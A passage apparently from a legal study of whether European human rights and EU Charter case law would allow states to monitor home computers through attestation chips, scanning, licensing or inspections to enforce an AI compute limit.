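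The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with a protected right and, if so, whether the interference had a proper legal basis, had a permitted purpose and was necessary. Purpose rarely decides a case. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Court accepted that Russia had a permitted purpose for a law that made messaging services store users' chats and help the security services decrypt them. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would also meet this condition, so the dispute would be about the other three questions.

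### Challenging a law that covers everyone

The European Court of Human Rights does not normally review laws in the abstract, so applicants have to show that a law has affected them. People under secret surveillance can seldom do so, because nobody tells them about it. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let officials open post and tap telephones without informing the targets afterwards. The court heard the case even though the lawyers could not prove that anyone had listened to them. According to the court's *Mass surveillance* factsheet, it ruled for Germany but described secret surveillance as characteristic of a police state and tolerable only where strictly necessary.

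In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a magazine editor complained that the security services could listen to his calls because Russian phone companies had to install equipment giving them direct access. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases, held that the mere existence of the law interfered with his private life, because the surveillance was secret and could reach any phone user, and he had no effective way to challenge it in Russia.

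The court applied similar reasoning in February 2026 to an association called Green Alliance. Bulgarian law let the national security agency place undercover officers in private organisations. The court unanimously found a violation because the law contained no effective guarantees against arbitrary use of this power (Vassileva, 2026, *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*).

Computer owners would therefore have little trouble bringing a case. Under status attestation, they would know that their machines were reporting to an agency. Under workload scanning, they might not know whether the software had reported them, but *Zakharov* covers that uncertainty. Delay would be a bigger problem, because applicants must try their national courts first. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to a Moscow court in March 2018 and won in Strasbourg in February 2024. A monitoring programme could run for as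 long before the Strasbourg court ruled on it.

### When a report from a computer is an interference

*S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008) concerned fingerprints and DNA that English police had kept from a boy acquitted of attempted robbery and a man whose prosecution had been dropped. The Grand Chamber held that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if nobody uses it later. In *Podchasov*, the court applied this rule to the messages that Telegram had to keep. Although Telegram is a private company, the court attributed the storage to Russia because Russian law required it. If a law made manufacturers collect the reports, the court would therefore hardly need to ask, as American courts do, when a company becomes the government's agent.

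Sales records would connect a machine to its owner, and the timing of its attestation reports could reveal the owner's habits. This weakens the argument a government might make that the reports describe a machine, not a person. The court has also protected records that don't include the content of communications. In *Guyvan v. Ukraine*, an employer obtained a worker's phone records, which listed his calls, his contacts and the countries he had visited. The court held that such records can reveal private aspects of a person's life, according to *Access to employee data on a work phone is a violation*, a report by the Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua.

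Workload scanning and compulsory inspection plainly interfere with Article 8 rights. In *Green Alliance*, sud.ua reports, the court said that a state's access to a device storing correspondence can be an interference with that correspondence, even long after someone sent or received the message. Under owner licensing, keeping a register of named chip owners would be a minor interference, and visiting them at home would be a more serious one.

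### What the monitoring law must spell out

People must be able to find the law that authorises monitoring and foresee how it will affect them, and the law must protect them against arbitrary use of the power. Where officials collect personal data, the European Court of Human Rights expects clear rules on what they may collect, how long they may keep it, who may see it, how they must protect it and when they must destroy it. In surveillance cases, the court often considers these rules together with whether the surveillance is necessary, because it relies on the rules to limit the intrusion.

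The court found that the Russian system in *Zakharov* violated Article 8. The law did not clearly define when officials could listen to calls, the bodies supervising the surveillance lacked independence, and people had no effective remedy because nobody had to tell them they had been monitored. Judges had to approve each interception, but the security services could connect to the network without showing the phone company a court order, which the court considered particularly prone to abuse.

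A monitoring agency with an open connection to every home computer would have the same problem, even if its staff had orders to ask only about the compute limit. A better design would use a chip that responds to one fixed query on a published schedule and accepts no other command. Owners would also need a way to find out what information the agency held about them. In April 2026, the court found a violation in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, in which Bulgaria's security agency had refused to disclose whether it had gathered information.

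A shrinking compute limit would make the law less predictable. The court accepts that laws can't be perfectly certain and sometimes have to adapt to changing circumstances. An agency could probably lower the limit if the statute set out the criteria and owners had time to comply. MIRI's draft, however, would allow an immediate change lasting up to thirty days. If a national law copied that power and attached penalties to it, an owner could object that a lawful machine had become unlawful before they had time to comply.

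Compulsory inspection might fail on the legality requirement alone. British police could once stop and search anyone in a designated area for articles connected with terrorism, without suspicion. The authorities had renewed the designation for all of Greater London continuously since 2001. In *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* (2010), brought by a protester and a journalist searched near an arms fair, the court found a violation because the law gave officers too much discretion. A law that let inspectors choose any private computer would give them at least as much. A published rota or random selection by an independent body would partly answer this objection, but judges would still have to decide whether the searches were necessary.

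### Bulk interception and weakened encryption

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights would dominate the argument about necessity. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021, the Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk under strict conditions. In *Podchasov*, a chamber of seven judges found it disproportionate to weaken encryption for everyone to read a few people's messages.

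#### The conditions in *Big Brother Watch*

The British intelligence agency GCHQ had tapped the cables that carry internet traffic. Bulk interception of this kind has four stages. Computers first copy large quantities of traffic, then search it automatically using selectors such as email addresses. Analysts read some of what remains, and the agency then stores the results, uses them or passes them on. The Grand Chamber reasoned that each stage is more intrusive than the last and therefore requires stronger protection. It called this approach *end-to-end safeguards*.

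Someone independent of the government must approve an interception operation at the start, after its purpose and scope are defined. The law must state when officials may order interception and whose messages they may collect. It must also control how analysts select, examine and share material, how long they keep it and when they erase it. An independent body must supervise the work, and people must be able to obtain an independent review afterwards. The court considers the system as a whole, so strength in one part can sometimes make up for weakness in another.

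The British system failed under Article 8 because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not list the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. These were faults in the rules, which a legislature could correct. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that Britain had by then updated its surveillance law.

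Critics say the court now checks procedures without properly asking whether the benefits of mass surveillance outweigh its harms. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) also points out that the judgment no longer treats officials' access to the data as a separate interference. A government defending computer monitoring would welcome both developments, because writing good procedures is easier than proving that the monitoring prevents disasters.

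#### The encryption ruling in *Podchasov*

In July 2017, Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. The six had used Telegram's "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. Telegram refused, arguing that it could obey only by creating a back door that weakened encryption for all users. Podchasov and 34 others challenged the order. Russia replied that terrorists had used secret chats to coordinate a bombing in St Petersburg that April and another attack that the authorities had prevented.

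The court accepted that criminals use encryption, but noted that they could also exploit a back door and that police had other methods, such as examining devices seized from suspects. It held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it risked making the service less secure for everyone. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on Podchasov's side, reports on its case page, *Podchasov v. Russia*, that the court was unanimous in finding a violation.

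The judgment has limits that a government could exploit. Russia gave the court no evidence to counter the claim that a back door would affect everybody. Another government might bring engineers who could show that its system was safer. The court also condemned general access to people's messages "without sufficient safeguards", which left open whether better safeguards could make such access lawful. Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, criticises the court for failing to rule on bulk data retention itself.

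Telegram's own case might have clarified some of this. However, according to Meduza's *Telegram's abandoned legal battle* (2025), the company began ignoring the proceedings in 2022 and the court dropped the case in April 2025.

#### Which judgment fits which measure

*Status attestation* is closer to *Big Brother Watch*. An agency would collect some information from everyone, filter it automatically and look closely at only a few people, so safeguards could become stricter at each stage. The agency would receive far less information than GCHQ did. But the Grand Chamber was mainly concerned with foreign intelligence and international communications, while attestation would cover every household in the country.

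*Breyer v. Germany* (2020) is an even closer comparison. German law made phone companies record the name, address and date of birth of every customer, including people who bought prepaid SIM cards. The court upheld the law by six votes to one, because these details were limited and did not reveal whom customers called or where they went. An attestation report is similarly narrow, but a computer would send one repeatedly, while a customer registers a SIM card once.

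Attestation would probably comply with Article 8 if the agency deleted each routine report soon after checking it. Keeping the reports for a long time would carry more legal risk. The legal newsletter IRIS notes that two days after *Podchasov*, the court found a violation in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, another case about keeping communications data. The chip's design also matters. A chip that only signs a status report leaves the owner's encryption intact, but one that let the agency install new firmware remotely would give hackers a way into every computer, which would make the measure much more like the one in *Podchasov*.

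*Workload scanning* resembles *Podchasov* more closely. The scanner would examine unencrypted files and messages on everyone's device to find a few offenders. The government could answer that GCHQ copied people's messages onto its own systems, whereas a scanner would send nothing unless it detected signs of possible AI training. That is a fair point, but software that can read everything on a computer and report to an outside body is dangerous if an intruder takes control of it.

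The court has not ruled on client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device. In *Podchasov*, however, it quoted an opinion by two EU data-protection bodies that such scanning would probably lead to substantial, untargeted access to unencrypted content, and it cited the opinion again when discussing the dangers of weakening encryption. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Telegram in Telegram's own case, reads the judgment as a direct challenge to laws that would have private messages scanned. Workload scanning would therefore probably breach Article 8 unless the government could show that the scanner was secure and that nothing less intrusive would work.

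*Owner licensing* differs from both cases because it would cover a small group of people who chose to hold powerful equipment, and it would not affect their encryption. The register should survive an Article 8 challenge for the same reasons as the one in *Breyer*. Whether the inspections are lawful depends on the law on searches.

### Searching homes and copying servers

The court has often considered searches by customs, tax and licensing officials who had no judge's warrant. In *Funke v. France* (1993), customs officers searched a man's house for details of foreign bank accounts. The court found a violation because the officers alone decided the number, length and scale of the searches.

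The best precedent for a government is *Camenzind v. Switzerland* (1997). In December 1991, Swiss radio monitors picked up a private phone conversation on a frequency reserved for aircraft. They traced it to Bruno Camenzind, a lawyer in Fribourg, whom they suspected of using an unauthorised cordless telephone. A manager at the telecommunications authority, not a judge, signed a search warrant. An official then spent almost two hours going through every room of the house, but checked only whether the telephones and televisions were approved models. He opened no drawers, read no documents and did not find the phone.

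The court held by eight votes to one that the search did not violate Article 8. It said it had to be particularly vigilant because no judge had approved the search, but it was satisfied by the safeguards in Swiss law and the limited scope of the search. Swiss law required the official to identify himself, explain his purpose, let the occupier attend and write a record. Camenzind had also seen his file and telephoned a lawyer before the search.

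An inspector who looked for an unlicensed AI chip and opened no files would be carrying out much the same search as in *Camenzind*. However, the Swiss authorities already had a recording that pointed to Camenzind, while compulsory inspection would reach people against whom there was no evidence. *Camenzind* therefore supports a narrower system, in which an official visits to check the hardware only after an attestation report shows that a limit is off. It would also support inspecting a licence holder whose records were inconsistent.

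Camenzind won a separate complaint under Article 13, which gives people a right to an effective remedy in their own country. The Swiss Federal Court had refused to consider his complaint about the search because the search was already over, and all nine judges of the European Court found a violation. A law on computer inspections would have to let owners challenge an inspection after the inspectors had left.

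*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) did not involve suspicion of a crime. In 2004, Norwegian tax officials ordered a company to let them copy everything on a server it shared with two other companies. The server held employees' private emails as well as business records. The court accepted the order by five votes to two, although no judge had approved it beforehand. The company had received a year's notice of the audit. When the companies complained, officials sealed the copy and left it unread until the complaint was decided. Company representatives could be present when the copy was unsealed, and officials were to destroy it after the review.

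Even a government that adopted all these safeguards would have trouble applying the ruling to homes. The court gave Norway more latitude because the applicants were companies, and it observed that they had made the officials' job harder by mixing their files on one server. It also treated a tax audit as less serious than a criminal search. The two dissenting judges thought the law too imprecise and the safeguards too weak even for companies. *Bernh Larsen* is therefore a much more useful precedent for inspecting a firm's AI cluster than for copying a family's laptop.

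Recent case law makes full copying harder to defend. In *Černý and Others v. Czech Republic* (December 2025), police had seized a suspect's smartphone and tablet, which contained his correspondence with his lawyers. According to sud.ua, the court found a violation because Czech law had no clear procedure for separating out privileged material. Inspectors who opened ordinary people's computers would regularly find messages to lawyers, so a programme that read files would need such a procedure for every visit. This is another reason to check only chips and firmware.

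Compulsory inspection of files at home would almost certainly violate Article 8. A hardware check without suspicion would be more likely to comply if it were rare, announced in advance and open to challenge, but the European Court of Human Rights has never come close to approving a general programme of such home visits.

### How much latitude a government would receive

The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some room, called the *margin of appreciation*, to decide what is necessary. Its width depends on the right at stake, the seriousness of the intrusion, the aim of the intrusion, and how far European countries agree. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Grand Chamber gave states wide latitude in choosing the kind of interception system they needed for national security, but less in how they ran it. A government could claim similar latitude to decide that home computers were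 a threat, but the Court would then look more closely at how it monitored them.

The margin would be narrower because monitoring would reach into the home and affect people whom nobody suspected, and because the first country to try it would be acting alone. Acting alone counted against the British government in *Marper*. No other country in the Council of Europe, the body to which all Convention states belong, allowed police to keep DNA indefinitely from anyone suspected of any recordable offence. The Grand Chamber said that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. A treaty that many European governments had joined would weaken the objection to acting alone.

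A parliament can widen the margin of appreciation by carefully examining a measure and its alternatives. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), a free-speech case, the court upheld a ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight, partly because Parliament had examined the alternatives at length. The majority did not require the government to prove that no milder rule would have worked. A legislature that had taken evidence on factory controls, licensing and attestation before choosing among them could cite this ruling. The ruling would be most useful for defending attestation. It would be least useful for defending scanning, because *Podchasov* suggests that some measures exceed any acceptable margin.

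Strong scientific agreement would also help a government defend compulsory monitoring. The court gave the Czech Republic wide latitude over compulsory childhood vaccination in 2021, when medical opinion strongly supported the policy. Experts disagree much more about whether AI trained on home computers could cause mass deaths, so a government would need specific evidence about the hardware it wanted to monitor.

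### Whether the duty to protect life could justify monitoring

A government might argue that human rights law requires it to act, because Article 2 of the Convention obliges states to protect people's lives as well as not to kill them. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and shot his father dead, and the family said the police had ignored the warning signs. The court held that the authorities must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime. It found that the police had not breached this duty.

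The *Osman* test does not suit general monitoring, since the danger from AI training at home would be uncertain, probably not immediate, and not directed at anyone in particular. The test might apply if police learned that a specific person was about to finish a deadly system, but they could then search that person's home on ordinary suspicion.

States also have a broader duty to regulate dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the risk. The Grand Chamber held that states must have rules for licensing and supervising dangerous activities. The ruling supports owner licensing if the government can show that large AI clusters are comparably dangerous.

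A government's most ambitious argument would draw on *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), in which an association of older Swiss women complained that their country was doing too little about climate change. The Grand Chamber held by sixteen votes to one that Article 8 entitles people to protection from serious effects of climate change on their lives and health, and that Switzerland had failed to set adequate limits on its emissions. A government could argue by analogy that leaving AI unregulated would also violate Article 8, and that privacy interests must therefore be weighed against a right to protection.

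That analogy has two weaknesses. The judges relied on a large body of climate science that governments had accepted, and there is no equivalent for AI risk. They also told Switzerland to adopt targets and a timetable but left it wide discretion over how to meet them. A duty to reduce a danger does not amount to a duty to monitor homes, particularly if controls on chip factories and data centres would achieve most of that reduction.

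The state's duty to protect life could not authorise monitoring by itself, because officials would still need a law giving them the power to collect reports or enter a house. In *Osman*, the court stressed that police must respect the limits on their powers, including those in Article 8. A government that wanted to suspend some of those limits in an emergency would have to derogate formally under Article 15.

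The duty could still help to justify a measure that had a proper legal basis. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented the police from making the internet provider identify the culprit. The court held that Finland had violated the boy's rights by protecting the culprit's anonymity so completely. The judges in *Podchasov* cited that ruling when they accepted that privacy must sometimes give way to the rights of others. But the Finnish police wanted to identify one person after a known offence. A government could therefore use the case to defend tracing a computer that had reported a disabled limit, but it would offer much weaker support for scanning all the others.

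## Applying the EU Charter's proportionality test

*Podchasov* did not decide whether better safeguards could make it lawful for a state to keep records about everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on that question several times since 2014 under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court classifies information by how much it reveals about people and decides which public purposes can justify recording each kind. A government that wants reports from every home computer would therefore need to show that the reports reveal very little.

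### When the Charter applies

Any EU regulation on home computers would have to comply with the Charter. A national law would have to comply only if the member state was implementing EU law, but the Court of Justice interprets that condition broadly. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), Swedish authorities prosecuted a fisherman for tax offences that included underpaying value added tax. The Court applied the Charter because EU law obliges states to collect that tax, even though Sweden had not adopted its penalties to implement an EU directive. A national monitoring law would probably also fall under the Charter, because EU data-protection rules cover most public bodies that handle personal data.

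A government might reply that EU law does not apply because its purpose was national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union calls "the sole responsibility of each Member State". In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), a case about French and Belgian surveillance laws, the CJEU rejected a broad version of this argument. Each country decides how to protect its security, but if it makes companies store or hand over customers' data, EU law regulates that processing. One of the Court's advisers had reasoned similarly earlier that year, according to ITPro's *‘National security’ can’t be used as an excuse to bypass privacy laws*. If officials collect the data themselves without requiring anything of companies, the Charter may not apply, which would leave only national constitutions and the European Convention. *National Security and New Forms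 of Surveillance*, which discusses spyware that governments buy and use, calls the reach of EU law here "unclear and convoluted".

Status attestation and workload scanning would both depend on private firms, because manufacturers would have to build the reporting system into their products. The 2020 ruling concerned phone and internet companies, not computer makers, so a government could try to argue that it does not apply. But a member state that banned the sale of computers without reporting firmware would also be obstructing trade in goods between member states, and it would have to respect the Charter when defending that barrier. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a European Parliament briefing (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), reports that several scholars make a comparable argument about national surveillance programmes, though others reject it. Compulsory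 inspection would have the best chance of falling outside the Charter if security officials carried it out with their own tools.

### The six steps of the test

Article 7 of the Charter protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data separately. It requires fair processing for specified purposes, lets people see what others hold about them, and puts an independent authority in charge of compliance. Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting either right, which judges turn into a checklist:

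1. *Basis in law.* Do clear and precise rules authorise the measure and define its limits?
2. *Essence.* Does the measure leave the core of the right intact?
3. *Public objective.* Does it serve an aim that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights?
4. *Suitability.* Can it help to achieve that aim?
5. *Strict necessity.* Would a less intrusive measure work as well, and does this one go further than it must?
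6. *Balance.* Is the aim important enough to justify an intrusion this serious?

The Court applied these steps in July 2026, in a case about Portuguese officials who had seized employees' emails while investigating suspected price-fixing and other breaches of competition law. According to the CJEU's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), a press release on the judgment, national law authorised the seizures. The essence of the rights appeared to be respected because officials did not have unlimited access to the emails and could use them only to find the conduct under investigation. Fair competition was a legitimate aim, and the judges saw no less intrusive method that would be equally effective. They accepted the lack of prior court approval because other safeguards applied, including a full review by a judge afterwards.

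A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would easily satisfy the third step and might not need much statistical evidence for the fourth. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that a 2020 study for the European Commission found that police could not say how often stored communications records had decided a case. The Court has nevertheless accepted that such records can be useful. A 2026 study of 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 found that crime fell once a retention law had been in force for at least a year, apparently because people felt watched and not because police caught more offenders. A monitoring agency could cite that result, although a law that deters ordinary criminals might not deter someone who knows how to disconnect a computer.

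#### The essence of a right

Most surveillance laws that fail the test fail at the fifth step, and the legislature can respond by passing a narrower law. A law that fails at the second step is harder to fix, because no danger is great enough to justify destroying the essence of a right.

The main precedent is *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), often called *Schrems I*. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data from Ireland to the United States, where the National Security Agency might read it. The Court struck down the European Commission's decision allowing these transfers. It held that a law giving public authorities general access to the *content* of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law giving people no way to see or correct data about themselves compromises the essence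 of the right to judicial protection.

The Court seldom finds that a measure damages the essence of privacy. It found no such damage where companies kept records of calls but not their content, or where airlines gave the state information about journeys. Status attestation should therefore pass the second step, provided owners can see and challenge what the agency holds. Workload scanning might not, because the scanner has to examine content.

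### When a state may record everyone

In 2006, the EU adopted a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of every customer's communications for between six months and two years. The records covered *traffic data*, such as who contacted whom and when, and *location data*, but not what anyone said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court declared the directive invalid. It accepted that the records could help the police, but found that the directive applied to practically everyone in Europe, including people without even a remote connection to serious crime, and did not properly restrict who could see the records.

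The day after the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's regulator that it would stop keeping its customers' traffic and location data. Sweden insisted that its national law still required the company to keep them. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that even the fight against serious crime cannot justify storing everyone's traffic and location data. States could store data about particular groups or places that objective evidence connected with serious crime.

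Governments then argued that terrorism was different. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court partly agreed and created an exception. A state may order companies to keep traffic and location data on all their users, without distinction, if it meets these conditions:

- The government can show that a serious threat to the country's security is "genuine and present or foreseeable".
- A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, can effectively review the order. The reviewer must check that such a threat exists and that the government is observing the required safeguards.
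- The order lasts only as long as is strictly necessary, although the government may extend it if the threat persists.

The Court normally requires some connection between the threat and the people whose data a company keeps. Under this exception, the existence of the threat is enough to establish that connection for everyone.

The Court was less strict about two other kinds of data. Companies may keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for a limited time to help fight serious crime. They may also keep customers' *civil identity* (the names and contact details behind accounts) to help fight any crime. The ruling sets no time limit for keeping civil identity data, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

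Germany tried shorter periods, requiring companies to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. A German court thought that this, together with strong safeguards, might be enough. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court of Justice disagreed, because even a few weeks of such data can support a detailed profile of someone's life, as TRT World's *EU court rules against customers' data collection law in Germany* reports. An agency therefore could not make a revealing record lawful just by deleting it quickly.

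#### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

In April 2024, the full Court relaxed its position on IP addresses in a second case called *La Quadrature du Net*. Copyright holders in France collected the IP addresses of people sharing films and music illegally. A public agency then asked internet providers for the customers' names so it could send warnings and refer repeat offenders to prosecutors.

Illegal downloading is not a serious crime, so the earlier rulings appeared to forbid storing IP addresses to pursue it. The Court allowed this provided that providers keep IP addresses in watertight separation from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a customer's private life. It reasoned that storing the addresses is not a serious intrusion if they are kept separate, and that an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who commits an offence online. The agency could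 send its first warnings without prior approval, but a court or independent body had to review the case before the agency linked a person's identity to the files again at the third stage.

The table gives the position after 2024.

| Data that companies keep on everyone | To fight ordinary crime | To fight serious crime | To meet a serious national-security threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | No | No, although targeted storage is possible | Yes, under a temporary and reviewable order |
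| IP addresses | Only with watertight separation | Yes, for a limited storage period | Yes, for a limited storage period |
| Civil identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Rulings and proposals in 2026

The Court may soon relax the rules further. In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, advised the Court on a Belgian data-retention law. The Court often follows such opinions but does not have to. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) explains that he would extend the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. A state could then make companies store everyone's data even to fight crime, as long as they kept the categories of data genuinely separate throughout and stored no more than strictly necessary. He still thought the Belgian law was unlawful, because it didn't require this separation and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long.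 Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that the seriousness of an intrusion would depend on how companies keep data as well as on what they keep.

Campaigners object that this would undo the case law. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, argue that strict rules on access cannot excuse unlimited storage, because the Court has always treated storing data and looking at it as separate intrusions. The Court had not yet ruled when they wrote in November 2026.

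There is no new EU retention law yet. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the Commission had suggested it might propose one by the end of June 2026, but that the plan had become less certain by July because at least one influential member state had reservations. Germany's cabinet has backed a national bill that would require providers to store IP addresses for three months. A Council of the EU paper on the EU plans records that most governments want to stay within the Court's limits, while some want to reconsider them as technology and crime change.

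The Czech Supreme Court applied the existing rules when it ruled for a journalist who had challenged his country's six-month storage of traffic and location data. It ordered a ministry to apologise to him, Taiwan's Liberty Times reported in January 2026. The law remains in force because that court has no power to repeal it, so governments can resist the Court of Justice's rulings for years. But the Court of Justice held in 2020 that national judges may not keep an unlawful retention duty in force temporarily. If it found that a monitoring law violated the Charter, the reports would legally have to stop immediately, even if the agency had no other way to enforce the ban.

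### Whether a permanent ban could use a temporary exception

The national-security exception would cover only some breaches of an AI ban. The Court defined threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Training a system that could kill large numbers of people would fit that definition, but most people who broke a compute limit would pose no such threat. The Court also does not let governments treat crime in general as a security matter. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), which arose from an Irish murder case, it held that even particularly serious crime is different from a threat to national security. Such a threat requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances", which the Court contrasted with the general and permanent risk that people will commit serious offences.

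A superintelligence ban responds to a danger that would last as long as people had the knowledge and hardware to train such systems. If algorithms kept improving, the danger from home computers would grow each year. A government could repeatedly renew an order to store data, since the CJEU accepted in 2020 that a threat may be ongoing. But the court also held that each order must have a foreseeable end and that the storage cannot be systematic.

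Mildebrath and González Vidal report one scholar's view that France is "creatively exploiting" the national-security exception, because the authorities have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994. France's highest courts have accepted this approach, but experts still disagree about whether it is lawful. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, argues that the exception requires a genuine and specific threat, and that France's highest administrative court distorted the Court of Justice's position. Berthélémy and Lund say that retention for national security has also become permanent in practice in Denmark.

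A government that followed the French example could at least point to a long record of terrorist attacks. For AI, it would need evidence that particular groups were trying to train a dangerous system and could do it on home hardware. Such evidence might justify an order for several months. A forecast that home computers will eventually become dangerous would resemble the general and permanent risk that the Court considered insufficient.

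The reviewing judges would also need to see the evidence, some of which might be secret. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes a related problem in Hungary, where security agencies could have foreigners expelled without telling them, or even the immigration authority, why they were considered dangerous. Hungarian judges could read the secret files, but that did not help the people concerned answer the allegations. In *ZZ* (2013), a case about the free movement of EU citizens, the Court of Justice held that a person facing secret evidence must at least be told the essence of the reasons. An owner whom the agency penalised on secret evidence could ask for the same.

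A legislature might require every computer to contain a reporting chip that transmits nothing unless a court has approved a temporary order. This would fit the exception much better than constant reporting. It would also leave long periods when owners could disable their compute limits undetected, so it would better suit a government that feared a sudden emergency than one trying to enforce a permanent rule.

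### Whether attestation is closer to an IP address or to general surveillance

Status attestation might not need the national-security exception. The 2020 ruling allows a permanent law requiring companies to store IP addresses, as long as they delete each address after a limited time, such as a few months. If the Court treated attestation the same way, a government could require the reports indefinitely.

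There are good reasons to treat attestation reports like IP addresses. An attestation report doesn't reveal whom the computer's owner contacts or what they read. It could be even less revealing than an IP address, provided the chip used an identity that no website or app could read. Websites record their visitors' IP addresses, which lets investigators trace someone's browsing, but only the agency would need to see the identity in an attestation report.

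Sending a report over the internet also reveals the computer's current IP address and the time. If a laptop reported every day, the agency could learn roughly where its owner had been and when they were awake. This information is close to the location data that the Court protects most strongly. A monthly report at a random hour would reveal far less, especially if a separate body removed the IP address before passing the report on.

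It also matters who receives the data. Internet providers hold IP addresses and officials see only the ones they ask for, whereas attestation reports would go to the agency automatically. On the day it decided the first *La Quadrature du Net* case, the Court ruled on a British law that let ministers make phone companies send bulk traffic and location data to the security services. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020) states that EU law forbids the general transmission of such data, as well as its general storage, even to safeguard national security. The exception the Court announced that day covers storage by companies. A government would have to argue that the British transfers were unlawful because the data revealed so much, and that the Court would not object to the automatic transfer of a few technical facts that reveal little.

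Sales records are the remaining problem, since they connect a machine with a person. The 2024 ruling suggests storing them separately. Retailers or an independent register could hold buyers' names, and the agency could ask for a name only after a machine had reported a disabled limit. The agency could first send a notice asking the owner to repair the computer, and would need independent approval to take further action if the problem persisted. This would resemble the French warning system, but a government should be careful with the comparison. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has warned that the 2024 reasoning cannot justify storing other revealing data.

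An agency able to enforce the ban would have difficulty arguing that its reports are not personal data. The Commission has proposed an amendment under which information would count as personal only for a body with reasonable means of identifying someone from it, according to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*. An agency with a legal right to request buyers' names would have those means, and without that right it could not enforce the ban against anyone.

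Root.cz's *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, a Czech report on a Council working group, says that governments want EU retention rules to make companies record the serial number of each connected device. If the Court upheld such a rule, a government could argue that attestation reveals no more than a serial number does. But the same plan would have companies store users' IP addresses and precise locations, so the Court might well object to the combination without deciding whether recording serial numbers alone is lawful.

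The judges would still have to consider strict necessity. The Court has repeatedly objected to laws that cover people with no link to wrongdoing, and attestation would cover such people by design. The Brussels Times' *EU data watchdog warns of risks to privacy in Europol reform overhaul* reports similar concern about a June 2026 proposal that would let the EU's police agency keep data for long periods on people unconnected with any crime. A government would have to explain why checks at factories, or reports from a random sample of computers, would not be enough. Its best answer is that neither would find most owners who disabled a limit at home. An infrequent report, deleted after a few weeks if nothing was wrong, would probably be closer to IP-address storage than to general surveillance, and might pass. A report at every start-up would probably fail, because it would produce the kind of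 record the Court rejected in *SpaceNet*.

### Automated screening and its mistakes

Workload scanning resembles the EU's system for screening air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send information about passengers, including their itineraries and payment details, to a police unit in each country. Software compares the information with police databases and preset signs of suspicious travel. A Belgian human-rights group challenged the system in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

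The Court had figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that, when officials checked the software's matches by hand, at least five out of every six people it had flagged were false matches. The judges thought this error rate reduced the system's value but did not make it unsuitable, since it had also identified some dangerous passengers. They upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. Under their interpretation, officials must review each match individually before acting on it. Countries may screen only for terrorism and for serious crime connected with air travel. They may not keep data on passengers who are not under suspicion for more than six months, although the directive allowed five years. The screening software may not use machine learning to change its own criteria.

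A government could cite this ruling to show that false alarms do not by themselves make a scanner disproportionate. But the share of false reports would probably be higher for home computers, because the targeted behaviour would be so rare. Suppose 200 million computers run a scanner and 1,000 of them are training forbidden systems. If the scanner detects 99 per cent of the forbidden runs and wrongly flags one lawful computer in a thousand, it would produce about 200,000 false reports and 990 correct ones, so more than 99 per cent of its reports would be mistaken.

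Checking a flagged computer owner would also be much more intrusive than checking a flagged airline passenger. An official can often clear a passenger by comparing a date of birth with a police file, but clearing a computer owner might require looking at what the computer was doing. A scanner that flagged 200,000 innocent people would therefore lead to many more searches of private devices.

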